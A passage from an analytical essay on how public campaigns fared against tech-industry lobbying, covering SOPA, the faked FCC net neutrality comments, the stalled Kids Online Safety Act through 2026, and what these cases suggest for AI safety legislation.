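In one day, the number of members of Congress publicly opposed to the bills rose from 31 to 101 and the number of supporters fell from 80 to 65, according to ProPublica. Leaders in both houses postponed the bills two days after the protest, and Congress did not take up either one again. In 2025, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, one of SOPA's leading opponents, introduced a narrower bill on blocking piracy sites.

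SOPA is the strongest case of mass pressure working quickly, but the protesters had unusual help. The sites that organised them reached most American internet users for free on the day of the protest. The sites' owners also had a direct interest in the result, because the bills threatened to make them responsible for policing links and uploads.

The bills were also in trouble before the protest. The White House had criticised them four days earlier, and the sponsors had started to back away from blocking sites. The protesters needed only to stop Congress from acting, which is easier than getting it to pass a law.

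### Net neutrality and the fake public

Net neutrality rules bar internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or from charging companies more for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted strong rules in 2015 after a large public campaign and repealed them in December 2017 by a party-line vote of 3 to 2. In a University of Maryland poll that month, 83 per cent of voters opposed the repeal after reading arguments from both sides.

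The FCC had invited public comments and received more than 22 million. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). About 8.5 million of these came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry. Most of the other fake comments supported net neutrality, including 7.7 million that one college student generated with software.

The industry ran its campaign through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members included AT&T, Charter and Comcast. According to the attorney general's account, quoted in Common Dreams (2021), marketing firms were supposed to attract people with gift cards and prize draws, then sign them up to support the repeal, but nearly all of them invented the responses instead. According to Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC*, the campaign cost $4.2 million, or slightly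 under 50 cents per fake comment, and also produced half a million letters to Congress.

This was a clear case of astroturfing. According to the attorney general's report, as quoted by Fierce Network, the organisers wanted to give FCC chairman Ajit Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Legislators who fear a lobby want the same cover from their constituents, but here the lobby tried to buy it for an official who agreed with it.

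The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew about the fraud, though they had ignored warning signs. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million (Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*). The findings came out more than three years after the repeal, which the penalties could not reverse.

The fake comments probably did not change the result. Pai had announced his plan before the comment period opened, and he had the votes. The main effect of the fake comments was probably to make the real ones easier to ignore. Ryan Singel of Stanford examined about 800,000 comments that people seemed to have written themselves, and found that 99.7 per cent opposed the repeal. But anyone could reply that the record was full of junk, and AI-written letters let people say the same in almost any dispute.

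### Whether the protesters' allies made the difference

Google and Wikipedia helped to stop SOPA in 2012, but the public had less help on net neutrality in 2017 and lost. Large technology companies supported net neutrality, and many joined an online protest that July, but most put in much less effort than they had in 2012. Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, had said that spring that net neutrality was no longer the company's main fight, because Netflix had become big enough to get the deals it wanted.

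Other differences could explain the results just as well. SOPA divided both parties, while net neutrality had become a dispute between them. The 2012 protesters were also pressing members of Congress who would face voters that November. FCC commissioners don't stand for election, and the president who had chosen Pai as chairman supported the repeal. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to restore the rules, with three Republicans in favour, but the House never voted on the question.

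Net neutrality's supporters did better in the states. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018. The FCC had tried to forbid such laws, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the agency couldn't impose a blanket ban on them after giving up its own authority to regulate net neutrality. Another court let California's law stand in 2022. The FCC restored the federal rules in 2024, but a court struck them down in January 2025, while California's law remained in place. States could use a similar argument if a federal agency tried to override their AI laws when Congress hadn't given that agency power to regulate AI.

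### A children's safety bill with 91 votes

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) had almost everything campaigners think a bill needs. Parents whose children had died after bullying or other harm online spent years lobbying for it. The bill would create a "duty of care" requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024, according to OPB's *Senate passes bill to protect kids online and make tech companies accountable* (2024). Microsoft, Snap and X had endorsed it, Good Morning America (2024) reports.

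The House never voted on KOSA. A Republican aide told Axios (2024) that the bill would have passed that day if the party's leaders had allowed a vote. The companies opposing it therefore didn't need to persuade hundreds of members who might have had to explain a vote against it to grieving parents.

Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Taps Ties to GOP Lawmakers to Stall Child Safety Bill* (2024) describes how large technology companies focused on lawmakers such as House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana, who had broad control over which bills reached the floor. Scalise's former director of floor operations, who was lobbying against the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) for clients including Google and the trade group NetChoice, sent conservative members a memo warning that platforms would censor anti-abortion material. Democratic lobbyists circulated a letter warning that the government could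 force companies to remove posts supporting LGBTQ people.

Scalise had raised $198,000 from the political committees of Amazon, Google and Meta since 2011. That is about $15,000 a year from three of the world's richest companies, which seems too little to buy the outcome of a major bill. The former aide's memo fits much better with the theory that lobbyists help their allies, because it gave sceptical Republicans an argument they could use. Some objections were also sincere. The ACLU opposes the bill on free speech grounds, though it has no obvious interest in protecting Meta's profits.

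Meta spent a record $18.9 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2024, according to Issue One's *Big Tech companies pump more than $51 million into lobbying this year* (2024), though that total covers lobbying on every subject. Some of the opposition to the bill may also have been astroturfing. The Tech Oversight Project (2024), which supported the bill, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Google and Meta used paid spokespeople who often didn't disclose the connection.

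The parents' side responded with advertisements in Louisiana, the home state of Scalise and Speaker Mike Johnson. The Journal's *Despite strong bipartisan support, bill to protect kids online fails to advance* reports that by December even Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. were urging Johnson to hold a vote. Johnson did not hold one, and the bill expired.

### The same bill in 2026

The House passed its own children's package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. It includes a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Platforms would instead need "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" for a shorter list of harms, which omits several mental health problems in the Senate's text. But Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, reports that critics, including state attorneys general, won a change to the preemption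 clause. It would have overridden state laws on similar subjects, but the version that passed leaves more protective state laws in place.

A Senate committee approved the stronger KOSA on 5 August. On 30 September, its sponsor Richard Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected (Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*). Paul had been one of three senators who voted against the bill in 2024, when 91 voted for it. His objection blocked only this fast procedure. Senate leaders could still have held a normal vote, but they had not set aside the several days it would take.

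KOSA's popularity has also made it useful in negotiations over AI law. Senator Marsha Blackburn is negotiating a deal with the White House that would trade limits on state AI laws for a package that could include KOSA, according to Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules*. If the deal went through, years of pressure from parents would have helped the AI industry get preemption.

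Parents have made more progress through the states. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement with most states that could cost it up to about $17 billion and would restrict how minors use Facebook and Instagram, if a court approves it. Tammy Rodriguez, whose 11-year-old daughter died in 2021, told Connecticut Public in *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026) that she still wanted a federal law covering every company. On 3 November, 45 attorneys general asked Congress for such a law (Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*).

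KOSA had not become law by early December. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators had included a separate bill on suing platforms over child sexual exploitation in a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill. Any children's online safety bill not passed before this Congress ends will have to start again in January.

### Venue, ally and durability compared

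| Case | Where it was decided | Industry allies of the campaign | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food labels in California and Washington | Ballot | Organic food companies, which were heavily outspent | None directly |
| Vermont's food labels | State legislature, then Congress | A few food companies | Four weeks of compulsory labels, then a weaker federal rule |
| California's privacy law | State legislature, under threat of a ballot measure | None of much weight | In force, and harder to weaken since 2020 |
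| SOPA and PIPA | Congress | Google, Wikipedia and Reddit | Neither bill returned |
| Net neutrality | Federal agency | Technology companies, with less effort than in 2012 | Federal rules gone, California's law in force |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Congress | Microsoft, Snap and X | No federal law by early December 2026 |

An industry ally seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a campaign to succeed. Mactaggart won without one, though he was rich enough to pay for his own campaign. KOSA's supporters had three large companies on their side but couldn't get a vote in the House. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of allies from other factors, and these six are unusual because they are all famous.

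The results match somewhat better with where each decision was made. Scalise and Johnson could stop KOSA by doing nothing, and few voters blame a politician for a vote that never happened. Mactaggart's deadline took that option away from California's legislators. But ballot votes don't always favour the public side, and the food companies won two of them.

Anthropic's support for AI safety laws looks more like Microsoft's endorsement of KOSA than Google's part in the SOPA protest. Anthropic has given money and its approval but hasn't asked its users to call Congress. Asking them to could backfire. In March 2024, TikTok showed its American users a message urging them to phone their representatives about a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. Callers, some of them children, flooded congressional offices. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same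 day, and several members said the calls had shown them how much influence TikTok had.
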